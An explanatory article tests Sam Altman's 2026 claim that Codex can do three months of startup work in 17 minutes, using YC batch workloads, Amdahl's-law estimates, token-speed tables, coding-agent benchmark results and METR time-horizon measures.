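# Sam Altman's claim that Codex does three months of startup work in 17 minutes

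## What did Altman say, and when?

On 2 September 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, appeared on stage in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Altman compared what a startup could do before and after the arrival of AI that writes software. "The work that we expected a startup to accomplish in three months," he said, "is now probably doable in, like, 17 minutes with Codex." The Indian news agency IANS reported the remark the same day in *AI cuts three months of work to 17 minutes* (2026), along with his comment that the world had not caught up with what this was going to mean.

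Altman spoke with Lutnick at the G20 Innovation Ministerial, a two-day meeting of ministers from the G20 group of large economies. The U.S. Department of Commerce and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the meeting, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that the two talked over the summit lunch, before an audience of commerce and technology ministers.

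Altman almost certainly made the remark on Wednesday 2 September. The Argentine news site Infobae gives that date, and IANS published its story at 23:50 Indian time that day, which was 2:20 p.m. in Chapel Hill. Some accounts give October because an article repeated the remark that month.

Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, an AI model that edits files, runs commands, reads the results, such as an error message or a failed test, and edits again until it stops or somebody stops it. The user describes the program they want in ordinary language. Unlike a plain chatbot, which gives the user code to paste in and try, an agent tries the code itself. The Hans India's *Sam Altman admits feeling "a little useless"* reports that OpenAI released a Codex app for Apple computers in February 2026, which let users set several agents to work at once on different parts of a project and then review the changes.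 The title refers to Altman's trial of the app, in which he built something from scratch, asked for further features, and found a couple of its suggestions better than his own.

The "three months" in Altman's comparison refers to the length of Y Combinator's startup programme, not to a general estimate of how long it takes to start a company. Y Combinator (YC) is an accelerator that invests in very young companies and coaches them in groups, called batches, for about three months. Altman was its president from 2014 to 2019, according to Stanford eCorner's *The possibilities of AI* (2024). Infobae introduces the 17-minute sentence with this history and describes a three-month programme for getting startups going, so the "we" in the sentence refers to the people who ran YC. Altman was comparing 17 minutes of Codex with the progress he and his colleagues used to expect from a company during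 the programme.

Infobae supports IANS's wording of the claim. It carries the same sentence in Spanish, with the same three months, the same "probably" and the same product. The only notable difference is that "in, like, 17 minutes" has become "about 17 minutes". This second source matters because IANS also puts quotation marks around one or two sentences that read more like a reporter's summary than speech. Another line from the talk, on small businesses, appears almost word for word in both IANS and Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump's Anti-Regulation Train*. A recording of the talk is on YouTube, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Altman Says the Use of AI is 'Non-Negotiable'*, which summarizes CNBC's report on the talk.

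### The seven-minute version

Altman had made much the same comparison in July 2026, but with seven minutes instead of 17. He was speaking at Startup School, a YC event for people who want to found companies. The newsletter The AI Corner, in *Sam Altman*, transcribed him as saying that what "took three months to build" in the early days "could now be done in like seven minutes by a coding agent". The middle of the transcribed sentence is garbled, but its meaning can be recovered from Infobae's report of the interview, in which Altman speaks of three months of work by each company during a YC cycle. Both accounts include the three months, the seven minutes and the coding agent.

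Altman's September claim was broader than his July one. In July he spoke of what companies *built*, which covers only the product. In September he spoke of the work that a startup was expected to *accomplish*. Taken literally, that includes the other things a company does in a YC batch, such as looking for users, finding out that they want something else, changing its plans and preparing to pitch to investors on the programme's closing day. The July claim is much easier to defend.

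The baselines differ as well. Infobae reports that Altman was contrasting the present with the startup scene of 2005, when he was a founder in YC's first batch. The July comparison is therefore with what a handful of people could program in one summer with the tools of two decades ago. In September, he compared Codex with what YC expected of startups when he ran it about ten years later, when founders had far better tools. If the 17 minutes are meant to replace a startup's work from that later period, the agent would have to do more in the same time.

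Altman probably meant the same thing both times and phrased it more loosely for the ministers. But his claim in Chapel Hill went beyond code to cover the whole early life of a company. IANS reports him as saying that, thanks to AI, founders now need far less time and far fewer resources to build a product from an idea, try it out and learn what customers think of it. He gave no figure in minutes for this broader claim.

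The figure also rose, from seven minutes in July to 17 in September. At Startup School, Altman predicted, in The AI Corner's transcription, that the next six months would feel like the last two years of progress in AI models. If both figures were timings of a coding agent on the same job, one would therefore expect the second to be lower, or at least no higher. The simpler explanation is that neither was measured, and that both were vivid ways of saying "minutes instead of months". The "like" before each number also suggests this. Alternatively, the job may have been different, which the change from "build" to "accomplish" would allow.

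### What surrounded the remark

Altman used the 17-minute claim to support a larger prediction, telling the ministers that AI would bring the greatest boom in entrepreneurship and small businesses the world had ever seen. He argued that people with good ideas had often failed to act on them because they could not raise the capital, hire the experts or manage a complicated supply chain, and that AI could now help with these things. He had already made nearly the same forecast on a podcast in August, according to ITPro's *We are about to see the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses* (2026), and had added that the AI industry, including OpenAI, had not talked about it enough.

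On stage, Altman gave the example of a struggling laundromat owner who had used ChatGPT to prepare marketing material, get advice on legal contracts and deal with his vendors. Altman called him the first person he had met who had worked out how to run a business effectively with AI. The story gives little support to the claim about Codex, because the laundromat already existed, the owner needed no software written and, by Altman's own account, the episode dates from soon after ChatGPT's release, long before today's coding agents.

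Altman gave closer examples off stage, in an interview at the same summit that Axios (2026) published on 7 September. He described a man who had used the model GPT-5.6 to make software for a narrow task in a small industry and had sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each of them pays that, the program brings in about $25,000 a month. Altman said the same software would once have cost millions of dollars in engineers' pay. He also mentioned a computer game, made with OpenAI's new model, that might appeal to a few thousand people, too few to have justified the expense before. Both examples are of software that became cheap enough to be worth making. Altman did not say how long the work took in either case, and the man who sold his software also had to find 50 customers.

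One exchange in Chapel Hill bears more directly on the 17-minute claim than any of the anecdotes. According to Infobae, Lutnick told Altman that having the smartest people in the world move in next door and work for you is not much use if you don't know what to ask them, and asked who would supply the context. Altman answered that OpenAI would not and should not supply it. The company would provide the engine, and users would have to work out which problems to apply it to. That answer is sensible, but it fits poorly with the claim about startups. Working out which problem to solve, and for whom, is a large part of what a young company does in its first three months. If founders still have to do that part, the agent can at most do the rest in 17 minutes.

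Altman hedged during the talk, but mostly about things other than the 17-minute claim. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that he did not want to overstate matters but was very excited about OpenAI's new model, and asking the audience to forgive him if he became "a little bit too enthusiastic". In Gizmodo's account, this leads straight into his forecast of a small-business boom. He also admitted to being biased and to defending his own business just before he compared a country that refuses AI with one that refused electricity a century ago, and Infobae ties the admission to that comparison. When he gave figures for the growth in AI use, counted in tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), he warned that he did not have the numbers in front of him and apologised for the approximation. He gave no such warning about the 17 minutes, and hedged that sentence only with "probably"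 and "like". It would be wrong to quote his admission of bias as if it were about Codex, or to treat the 17-minute figure as one he had checked.

### What Altman stood to gain

Altman has a commercial interest in the claim, whether or not he said so at the time, because OpenAI sells Codex as part of its paid ChatGPT plans. The company had spent much of 2026 promoting Codex to a wider public, including with a Super Bowl advertisement. The interviewer in Every's *How OpenAI's Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent* saw the advertisement as a strategic shift, since OpenAI had been aiming the product at professional engineers a few months earlier. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz reported in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had given up video generation and was building a single application for coding, chat and web browsing. A remark that anyone with an idea can now do three months of startup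 work in 17 minutes fits that campaign well.

Axios (2026) reported on 3 September that OpenAI would release its next model, Astra, "any day now", and Altman said twice on stage that a new model was coming soon, without naming it. He said that the 17-minute feat was doable "now" and "with Codex", but Codex runs on whichever model OpenAI puts into it, and Altman had been using a stronger one than the public had. It is unclear from the reported sentence which model he meant.

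His hosts wanted an optimistic message, so nobody on stage had much reason to ask how Altman had arrived at the 17-minute figure. Lutnick said beforehand, in Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026), that he had filled the day with "the great American technologists of our time" and that making American technology successful around the world was an important part of his job. The US delegation was also pressing the other members for a hands-off approach to AI rules, which largely matches what the big AI companies want, as Insurance Journal's *US Urges Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation at G20 Tech Meeting* (2026) noted.

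Altman has a stake in the claim, but his impression that the work now takes far less time deserves some weight, because he has watched many startups go through their first three months and sees new models before almost anyone else. A figure as exact as 17 minutes, however, should come from a test with a named product, a starting instruction, a clock, and an agreed standard for when the work is finished. Neither IANS nor Infobae reports that Altman mentioned such a test, and OpenAI does not appear to have published one for either the 17-minute or the seven-minute figure.

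OpenAI has published examples of Codex saving time on other work. In October 2026 it illustrated how its staff work by describing engineers using Ultrafast, a high-speed mode of Codex, to find out why one of their systems had broken. It reported that such investigations had gone from hours to minutes. Finding a fault in an existing system that the engineers know well is a much narrower job than getting a new company through its first three months.

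## How large a speed-up would the remark imply?

The hours in three months of startup work are easy to estimate, but the work itself is harder to define because YC accepts companies at very different stages and does not set them all the same task.

### What a company does in a batch

YC wants each company to be in much better shape after three months than when it arrived. For most startups, this means a better product with more users, and more options for raising money, according to Y Combinator's *What Happens at YC*. Companies arrive at very different stages. According to Y Combinator's *Frequently Asked Questions*, on average 40% of the companies in a batch are "just an idea" when YC funds them, and most have no revenue, but 7% in recent batches were already taking in more than $50,000 a month.

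The batch leads up to Demo Day, when founders present their companies to investors. YC's co-founder Paul Graham explained in *What Happens At Y Combinator* (2010) that a startup didn't have to show anything specific that day, but only had to be as convincing as it could for its stage. Altman's "work that we expected" therefore has no agreed list of tasks, and testing his claim requires picking a typical company. A company that arrives with an idea and no software is a fair choice, since it leaves the most for Codex to do.

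Such a company first has to decide what to build. Founders change their minds about this more than outsiders realize, and Graham estimated that by Demo Day perhaps 15% of companies were working on new ideas that came from talks with YC's advisers. Next the founders build a first version, which only needs to be useful enough that some people are glad it exists. In Graham's time, the startups showed one another what they were working on at Prototype Day, about four weeks in. Then they launched, which meant explaining the product to users and the press. Graham wrote that the most common problem after a launch was that users did not like the product enough, so the founders had to find out why and change it. In the later weeks they also worked out how much money to raise and from whom, and they spent much of the last week rehearsing their presentations.

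Much of this work happens away from the keyboard. In *YC's Essential Startup Advice*, Geoff Ralston (2017) told founders to launch right away, even with a mediocre product, and to win their first customer by any means necessary, including manual work they could never keep up for a thousand customers. His example was Airbnb, whose founders visited their early hosts and photographed their homes. Bookings improved, and the founders learned what their hosts needed.

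Altman gave similar advice when he ran YC. *Startup Playbook* (Altman, 2015) collects what he and his colleagues used to tell their companies, and is probably the best written record of what the "we" in his sentence expected. Altman wrote that during the programme, founders should build their product, talk to users, and do little else besides eat, sleep, exercise and see the people they love. He wanted them to recruit their first users one at a time, watch them use the product, and handle sales and customer support themselves. He advised companies that sold to other businesses to get a letter of intent from a customer before writing any code, and if one was in trouble, he asked whether it had at least 10 paying customers.

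Codex can plausibly take over the software part of this work: writing the program and the website, connecting a payment service, fixing bugs, and making changes that users ask for. Choosing the problem, watching users, selling, and persuading investors are not software tasks. An AI model can do part of some other jobs. It can draft a pitch or the text of a front page, but a founder still has to decide whether the draft is true and deliver the pitch.

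### From three months to 17 minutes

A YC batch lasts 13 weeks, according to Observer's *Garry Tan Says A.I. Is Changing Who Gets Into YC* (2026). One person working 40 hours a week for 13 weeks puts in 520 hours, or 31,200 minutes. Doing that work in 17 minutes would be about 1,835 times as fast.

That is a low estimate of the work in a batch. YC expects founders to work full-time, its own events take up only a few hours a week, and it advises people against founding a company alone. Two founders who each work 60 hours a week put in a total of 1,560 hours, so Codex would reduce the labour by a factor of about 5,500. Because the founders work at the same time, they finish in 780 working hours, and the speed-up would be about 2,750.

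| Work before Codex | Minutes | Factor if Codex takes 17 minutes | Factor if Codex takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person, 40 hours a week | 31,200 | 1,835 | 4,457 |
| Two founders, 60 hours a week each, by the clock | 46,800 | 2,753 | 6,686 |
| Two founders, 60 hours a week each, labour added up | 93,600 | 5,506 | 13,371 |

The last column uses Altman's July figure of seven minutes. For one person, the speed-up fell from about 4,460-fold in July to 1,835-fold in September, although both remarks described three months of work. This is another sign that he meant neither figure exactly. The AI Corner was just as loose with his July remark when it announced that the cost of building had fallen 1,000-fold. A reduction of that size would turn one person's 520 hours into 31 minutes.

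A fair test should therefore not hold Codex to exactly 17 minutes. If it did the work in an hour, the factor would still be 520, and most people would say that Altman had been roughly right. If it took an eight-hour day, the factor would be 65. That would still greatly change how companies start, but Altman's 17 minutes would be too low by a factor of 28. If it took a full working week, the factor would be 13, and it would be wrong to describe the time in minutes.

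The speed-up also depends on whether human time is counted. Altman seems to have meant the time Codex spends working, but somebody has to write the instructions first and look at the result afterwards. If that takes another 17 minutes, the one-person factor halves to about 920.

Some of the speed-up has nothing to do with AI. Altman's July comparison went back to 2005, when a founder offering an online service usually had to rent or buy a server and maintain it. Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006, and founders can now get ready-made components for logins, payments, maps and messages. A good programmer without AI could probably rebuild many products of that time in much less than three months, especially since someone else has already worked out the design.

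Suppose, for illustration, that such a programmer needs three weeks, or 7,200 minutes. Better tools and a known design then account for a factor of 4.3, and a seven-minute Codex run accounts for a factor of about 1,030. Their product is the 4,460 in the table. The correction is smaller for the September claim, because founders already had cloud services and many of these components when Altman ran YC.

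### The part of the work that stays slow

All these factors assume that Codex speeds up the whole job. If it speeds up only part of it, the rest soon takes up nearly all the time. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, and engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law. Let *p* be the share of the original working time that gets faster, and *s* the factor by which it gets faster. A 13-week job then takes

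13 weeks × ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The term 1 − *p* is the time taken by work that doesn't speed up, and *p*/*s* is the time taken by work that does, both as fractions of the original total. Suppose software is half of what founders do in a batch and Codex does it 1,835 times faster. The software half would take under nine minutes instead of six and a half weeks, but the other half would still take six and a half weeks, so the company would finish in about half the time.

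| Share of the work that Codex speeds up | Time for the whole job | Overall speed-up factor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 weeks | 2 |
| 80% | 2.6 weeks | 5 |
| 90% | 1.3 weeks | 10 |
| 99% | 5.5 working hours | 95 |
| 99.9% | 48 minutes | 650 |

If an agent takes over a share *p* of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*), however fast the agent is. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies this limit to work with AI agents, where the slow part is whatever is unfamiliar in a task and needs human thought. Under Altman's claim, even if Codex took no time, the founders could spend only 17 of their 31,200 minutes on everything else, which a single proper conversation with a customer would use up. Codex would therefore have to take over at least 99.95% of the work.

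The agent's exact speed, by contrast, matters little. If software is 80% of the job and Codex does it 10 times faster, three months of work takes about 3.6 weeks. At 1,835 times faster it takes 2.6 weeks, so nearly all the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement.

*Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), written from inside a large organization, reports that a tenfold gain in coding productivity brought only modest gains across the whole software development process. A startup with two founders has fewer people to consult and fewer approvals to wait for, so it should benefit more from faster coding. But its founders also have to find customers and money, which programmers in a large organization can leave to others.

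*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) draws on earlier studies of coding assistants to suggest that AI brings gains where work is easy to check and losses where it is hard to check. An agent can check within seconds whether a program runs, but founders have to put the program in front of people and wait to find out whether anybody wants it.

Altman could reply that AI speeds up the other tasks too. IANS reported that in Chapel Hill he included testing a product and collecting customer feedback among the things that now take much less time. This is a reasonable point, and the formula can account for it. If software is half the work and almost vanishes, and AI makes the other half twice as fast, the 13 weeks shrink to about three and a quarter, which is four times faster overall. To get anywhere near 17 minutes, AI would have to speed up the talking and selling about as much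 as the programming, but those tasks depend on other people, who don't respond a thousand times faster than before.

Altman's remarks elsewhere suggest he knows that coding is no longer the slow part of building a startup. In an onstage conversation recounted by Axios, he said that technical talent was for a long time the most important ingredient in a founding team, but that he now wants to fund people who deeply understand their users and can't code at all. Garry Tan, who runs YC today, has likewise said that it gives more weight to founders' taste, agency and skill in managing a product, according to Observer. Amdahl's law would predict this, since founders who can get code with almost no effort are held back mainly by everything else.

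A better defence of Altman is that founders can use the speed to attempt more in the same three months instead of finishing early. *The Novelty Bottleneck* makes this point with Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law that lets the amount of work grow with the power available to do it. YC's companies seem to be attempting more. Tan said in March 2026 that in some batches about half the startups were producing 10,000 to 20,000 lines of code a day. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, but nobody types that many by hand. According to Infobae's *Sam Altman aseguró que la IA aceleró la creación de startups* (2026), Altman also said in July that "hard tech" companies, which take on difficult technological problems, had grown from 5% to 10% of YC's startups to about 25%.

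The 13-week length of a YC batch is weak evidence against Altman's claim, because YC sets the length in advance and a company whose first version is ready on the first day can spend the remaining weeks improving it. In the *Startup Playbook*, Altman described a cycle in which founders talk to users, improve the product and talk to users again, and observed that companies usually turn out better the faster they repeat it. Codex could make each round much shorter, so founders could fit in many more. The company would then be better after three months, which is valuable but different from doing three months of work in 17 minutes.

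### Three readings of the claim

Altman's sentence can bear at least three meanings, which need different evidence.

The most modest reading is that Codex can produce a first version of the software in about 17 minutes. This is close to what Altman said in July, when he spoke only of building. It also requires a smaller speed-up than the table suggests, because a first version normally took less than the whole batch. If a lone founder had one ready by Prototype Day, after four weeks, the work took 160 hours and the factor is about 565. One can test this reading by giving Codex a product description, timing it and checking whether the resulting program does its main job.

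A more demanding reading is that Codex can produce a product fit for paying customers. Such a product has to keep users' data safe, handle payments correctly and keep working when people use it in unexpected ways. The man Altman met who had sold his software to 50 people had such a product, and well over the 10 paying customers that Altman used to ask about. A timed demonstration cannot show whether Codex can produce one in minutes. Better evidence would come from the history of real projects, from the first instruction to the day when strangers rely on the result, including the hours people spent on testing and repairs.

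The September wording suggests the broadest reading, in which the claim covers all the progress a startup makes in three months. This can't be true of any company that has to talk to customers, because those conversations alone would take longer than 17 minutes. Some steps also involve waiting for other people. Graham warned founders that a venture capital firm could take weeks to decide, and no coding agent can shorten that wait. AI may still get young companies to customers and revenue considerably sooner than before, and figures from startups can show whether it does.

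## What can Codex build in 17 minutes?

Some coding agents can turn a one-page description into a mostly working web application in less than 17 minutes. OpenAI's models take about 40 minutes or more in the most relevant public test, although a faster mode of Codex might bring them close to Altman's figure. Most of that time is spent on many small steps that have to run one after another.

### A run from request to handover

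Zeeter is a small social network used as an example application in *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), a test by Vals AI, a company that compares AI models. Zeeter's users sign up, post short messages, follow one another, like and comment on posts, and search for people.

A Codex run begins when the user asks for something in ordinary language. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) explains that Codex adds OpenAI's standing instructions, a list of tools the model may use, the folders it may change, and rules on when it must ask the user before running a command. Codex then sends the whole text to the model, which returns either a closing message for the user or a request to use a tool. If the model requests a tool, Codex runs it, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. Bolin calls this the agent loop, and one user request can involve hundreds of tool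 calls.

The model uses one tool to keep a plan. For Zeeter, it might list the database, sign-up page, message feed and search page, and revise the list as it works. Another tool runs typed commands, which the model can use to create files, install ready-made components, start the program and test it.

When a command fails, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the problem. Vals AI found that most models got the installation commands wrong at first, and that even the best generally needed a second or third try. Another common problem was connecting the page in the user's browser to the database, which weaker models took many rounds to do or never managed.

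GPT-5.2-Codex, an older OpenAI model, took 212 actions to build Zeeter, and the 14 models in that comparison ranged from 56 to 264. To complete 212 actions in 17 minutes, a model would have to average less than five seconds per action, including its reasoning and the wait for each result. If Codex needs permission to run a command while the user is away, the run stops until they return.

The text also gets longer with every round, and a model can take in only a limited amount at once. The limit is 1.05 million tokens for the model described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version so that the model can continue, but the shorter version may lose a detail of the original request.

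The run ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes its closing message, whether or not the app works. Vals AI often saw models submit their work with plenty of turns left. Somebody still has to open Zeeter and check that the follow button works.

### Several agents at once

According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, running several agents in parallel can shorten a job and keeps test logs and notes out of the main conversation, where they would bury the requirements. The user normally has to ask for these extra agents, but at a setting called Ultra, which only some accounts have, ChatGPT can also delegate work on its own. OpenAI warns that these runs use more tokens than a similar run with one agent, because each agent uses the model separately.

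More agents are not always better. Codex's command-line version allows up to six at a time by default, which Daniel Vaughan considers too many for most tasks. In *CAID* (2026), Vaughan draws on research into how agents can divide up programming work to recommend four agents for building a software library and two for jobs such as reproducing a research paper.

Some steps depend on others. Zeeter's feed, comments and follow button all use the same database, so one agent first has to decide how the database stores users and messages. If two agents start before that, they may assume different designs, and one will have to redo its work. At the end, an agent has to put the parts together and run the whole program, because some faults appear only then. Daniel Vaughan notes that Codex's users have to specify this order themselves.

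Suppose one agent spends three minutes on the design and four on the final assembly and testing. In a 17-minute run, that leaves ten minutes for four agents to work in parallel. A single agent would need 47 minutes to do the whole job, so the run is about 2.8 times as fast, not four times.

### How much code fits into 1,020 seconds

A model writes one token after another, so its speed limits how much code an agent can produce in 17 minutes, or 1,020 seconds. OpenAI has published several widely different speeds.

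At its developer conference on 30 September 2026, OpenAI introduced an Ultrafast mode for GPT-6 Astra that produces up to 300 tokens a second in Codex, up to eight times the normal speed, according to IT之家's *最高每秒 300 个词元* (2026), a Chinese news report. That implies a normal speed of about 37 tokens a second. In August, OpenAI had offered an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 750 tokens a second, but only to selected customers, according to its *Previewing Ultrafast*. So when Altman spoke on 2 September, a few companies could already use one of OpenAI's best models at that speed. The fastest is a smaller model from February, which writes more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026).

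This estimate assumes that a line of code takes ten tokens. Real lines vary a good deal, but the assumption is good enough for a rough limit. If the model spends half the run writing and half waiting for commands and tests, and half of what it writes is reasoning, commands or code that it later replaces, a quarter of the theoretical maximum ends up as finished code.

| Model and mode | Tokens per second | Tokens in 17 minutes | Lines if every token were code | Lines if a quarter were |
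|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, normal speed (implied) | 37.5 | 38,250 | 3,825 | about 960 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | 300 | 306,000 | 30,600 | 7,650 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast preview | 750 | 765,000 | 76,500 | about 19,100 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 1,000 | 1,020,000 | 102,000 | 25,500 |

A small web application often needs only a few thousand lines of code. GPT-6 Astra would struggle to write that much in 17 minutes at normal speed, but in Ultrafast mode it could write 7,650 lines, which is more than enough. That is also a large part of the 10,000 to 20,000 lines that many YC startups now produce in a day, according to Garry Tan. At the price reported by IT之家, $300 per million output tokens, 17 minutes of continuous output would cost about $92, far less than a programmer earns in three months.

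The figure for Codex-Spark is much less realistic. The model can take in only 128,000 tokens at once, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a real-time coding model* (2026), so at full speed it would reach that limit in just over two minutes. It also doesn't run tests unless asked. It makes more mistakes than the larger GPT-5.3-Codex, scoring 58.4% against 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done through typed commands, as The Decoder's *OpenAI has yet another new coding model* reports. OpenAI designed it for quick edits with a programmer watching rather than for building a whole product alone.

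Codex's current models are GPT-6.2 Astra, for the hardest projects, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, which should help in a short run as much as higher speed would. Their Ultrafast mode is up to 4.5 times as fast as normal, according to TecnoAndroid's *GPT 6.2 Astra e Sol arrivano su ChatGPT e Codex* (2026). It is available for Sol on a plan costing about €185 a month, and for both models at about €460. Most people who try to repeat Altman's feat on a cheaper plan will get normal speed.

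### Whole applications, timed

The table shows how much code a model could write, but not whether the code would work. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 descriptions of web applications to test whether AI models can build a working application from nothing. Each description is less than a page long and in non-technical language. Vals AI generated the ideas with language models, drawing on consulting case studies, freelance programming jobs and typical startup applications, so the test suits Altman's claim fairly well.

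The model works alone for up to five hours or 1,000 turns. Then a second AI system opens the finished application in a browser and tests it the way a person would use it, for example by signing up, creating a record and submitting a form. Each application has 20 to 60 of these tests, and it passes a test only if every step succeeds. The score is the average share of tests passed.

Vals AI's results of 3 December 2026 cover 53 models. These are some of the strongest and some of the fastest:

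| Model | Tests passed | Cost per application | Run time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% | $22.13 | 40 min 37 s |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% | $6.76 | 23 min 38 s |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% | $3.23 | 47 min 51 s |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% | $7.92 | 44 min 12 s |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 76.2% | $4.55 | 14 min 25 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 74.6% | $0.58 | 16 min 14 s |
| Wonder | 67.1% | $1.80 | 5 min 50 s |
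| Muse Ember | 64.0% | $0.05 | 2 min 48 s |

Fourteen of the 53 models averaged less than 17 minutes. The best of them, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, had a pass rate about three percentage points lower than GPT-6.2 Sol's and took less than a third of the time. Wonder and Muse Ember took less than the seven minutes that Altman mentioned in July, but failed about a third of their tests. So 17 minutes is not an absurd figure for a first version of this size.

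But none of the fourteen is an OpenAI model. OpenAI's fastest entry, GPT-6 Luna, took 37 minutes and passed 65% of its tests. The comparison is not quite fair to Codex, because Vals AI ran every model in OpenHands, another program that carries out a model's tool requests, and the same models might be faster or slower in Codex.

Ultrafast mode, which writes 4.5 times as fast, could make up much of the difference. If GPT-6.2 Astra spent all 44 minutes of its run writing at normal speed, Ultrafast would cut the run to just under ten minutes. But the mode doesn't speed up installations or tests. It could bring the run down to 17 minutes only if the model spent at least 79% of the original time writing, rather than on commands and other delays. Vals AI doesn't report that share, so a 17-minute run with OpenAI's current models is plausible but unproven.

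Using fewer tokens doesn't necessarily make a run shorter. GPT-6.2 Astra used less than half as many tokens per application as GPT-6 Astra, and the cost fell from $38.51 to $7.92, but the run took five minutes longer. Vals AI's token counts are also a poor guide to how much code a model wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra used 7.1 million tokens per application, or about 2,700 a second, far more than it could have written. Nearly all of them must come from text that the model reread at each step.

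Scores have risen quickly. In spring 2026 the best model scored 58%, according to Tran and colleagues. The top score is now 83.5%, although Vals AI has since made the grading stricter. Before that change, an application passed a test if 90% of the steps worked.

An application with 40 tests would fail eight or nine of them at GPT-6.2 Astra's average failure rate. Some of those failures may be trivial, such as a date in the wrong format, but others could stop people from signing up. Vals AI reports that no model consistently produces applications that pass every test.

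The test also leaves out some of the work a founder would face. Product managers and engineers checked that each description was clear and could be built. The database, email system and payment service are ready to use, and payments run in test mode, without real money. The score doesn't cover security, and Vals AI asks visitors to its copies of Zeeter not to enter sensitive personal data or reuse a password.

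### Two short builds from early 2026

Two well-known accounts from programmers better illustrate what people do with such short runs. Both describe the kind of speedup Altman had in mind, though neither includes a timing of Codex.

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and one of OpenAI's founders, described on X how a coding agent had built a dashboard for his home cameras. He asked it to log in to a small computer, install an AI model that could interpret video, build a simple web page, test everything, set the system to start automatically and write a report. The agent worked for about 30 minutes, ran into several problems and solved them without his help. Karpathy wrote that three months earlier this would have been a weekend project. If a weekend means 16 hours of work, the agent was about 32 times faster.

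The agent finished what Karpathy had asked for, but that was only a basic page for his own use. It needed no customer accounts or payments, and if it broke, only Karpathy would be affected. He also knew exactly which components he wanted. Someone who didn't know that such a video model existed would have needed longer to write the request, and probably several attempts.

Jaana Dogan, an engineer at Google, reported a more dramatic case in early January 2026. Her team had been working since the previous year on how to coordinate many AI agents across many computers. She gave a short description of the problem to Claude Code, Anthropic's rival to Codex, and wrote on X that it generated what the team had built in that year in an hour. Many people repeated this as a year of work done in an hour.

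Dogan soon added that her team had built several versions during the year, and that she had based her description on the ideas that survived. Claude Code produced a toy version, useful as a starting point but not ready for production. It therefore took an hour to write a prototype of a design the team had already worked out, but it didn't do the year of work that taught them which design was worth building. Dogan was still impressed by the quality, and because she is an experienced engineer, her surprise is some evidence of what the tool can do. But a startup at the beginning of a YC batch, like Dogan's team a year earlier, doesn't yet know what to put in the description.

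### Which first versions fit

Codex can build a simple tool from familiar parts well within 17 minutes, such as a booking form for a hairdresser, a page that compares suppliers' prices, or a dashboard that shows a company's sales from a spreadsheet. These tools need few screens and little more than a database, and a founder can quickly see whether they work. At GPT-6 Astra's normal speed, even these tools would have to be small.

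An application like Zeeter, with accounts, several kinds of user actions and perhaps test payments, is a borderline case. The fastest agents can produce one within 17 minutes, but with faults. It may be good enough to show to a friend, an adviser or the other founders at an event like YC's Prototype Day, where a broken search page wouldn't matter much. It wouldn't be good enough to charge strangers for, and we'd have to look at the history of real products to see how long it takes to get from a demo to that point.

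Other first versions can't be finished in 17 minutes, however fast the model writes code. A phone app has to pass the app store's review before most people can install it, and a company has to open an account with a payment provider before it can take real payments. A program that learns from large amounts of data may need hours of computing before anyone can tell whether it works. If the software controls a machine, somebody has to try it on that machine. Some problems are too hard for the model at any speed, which is why researchers also measure how long a task a model can complete.

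Borderline cases may need several runs. The founder tries the first version, lists what is broken, and sends the agent back to fix it. If that takes four hours instead of 17 minutes, and a lone programmer would once have needed the four weeks before Prototype Day, or 160 working hours, the agent is still 40 times faster.

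## How large a software task can an AI agent complete?

The best public AI models now complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, if a computer can check the answer. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, far short of the 520 hours one person would put into a YC batch. An agent has rebuilt an existing program, which might take a person three months, but it took the agent 14 hours.

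### How METR measures the size of a task

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the best-known measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., March 2025). The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. Models usually complete tasks that take a person a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. The researchers fitted a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time, which they call the model's 50% time horizon.

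The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50% whatever the value of *b*. METR calculates *b* from each model's results. As an example, if *b* = 1, the odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. A model with a 27-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 6.75 hours, and about 5% of the time on a task of 520 hours.

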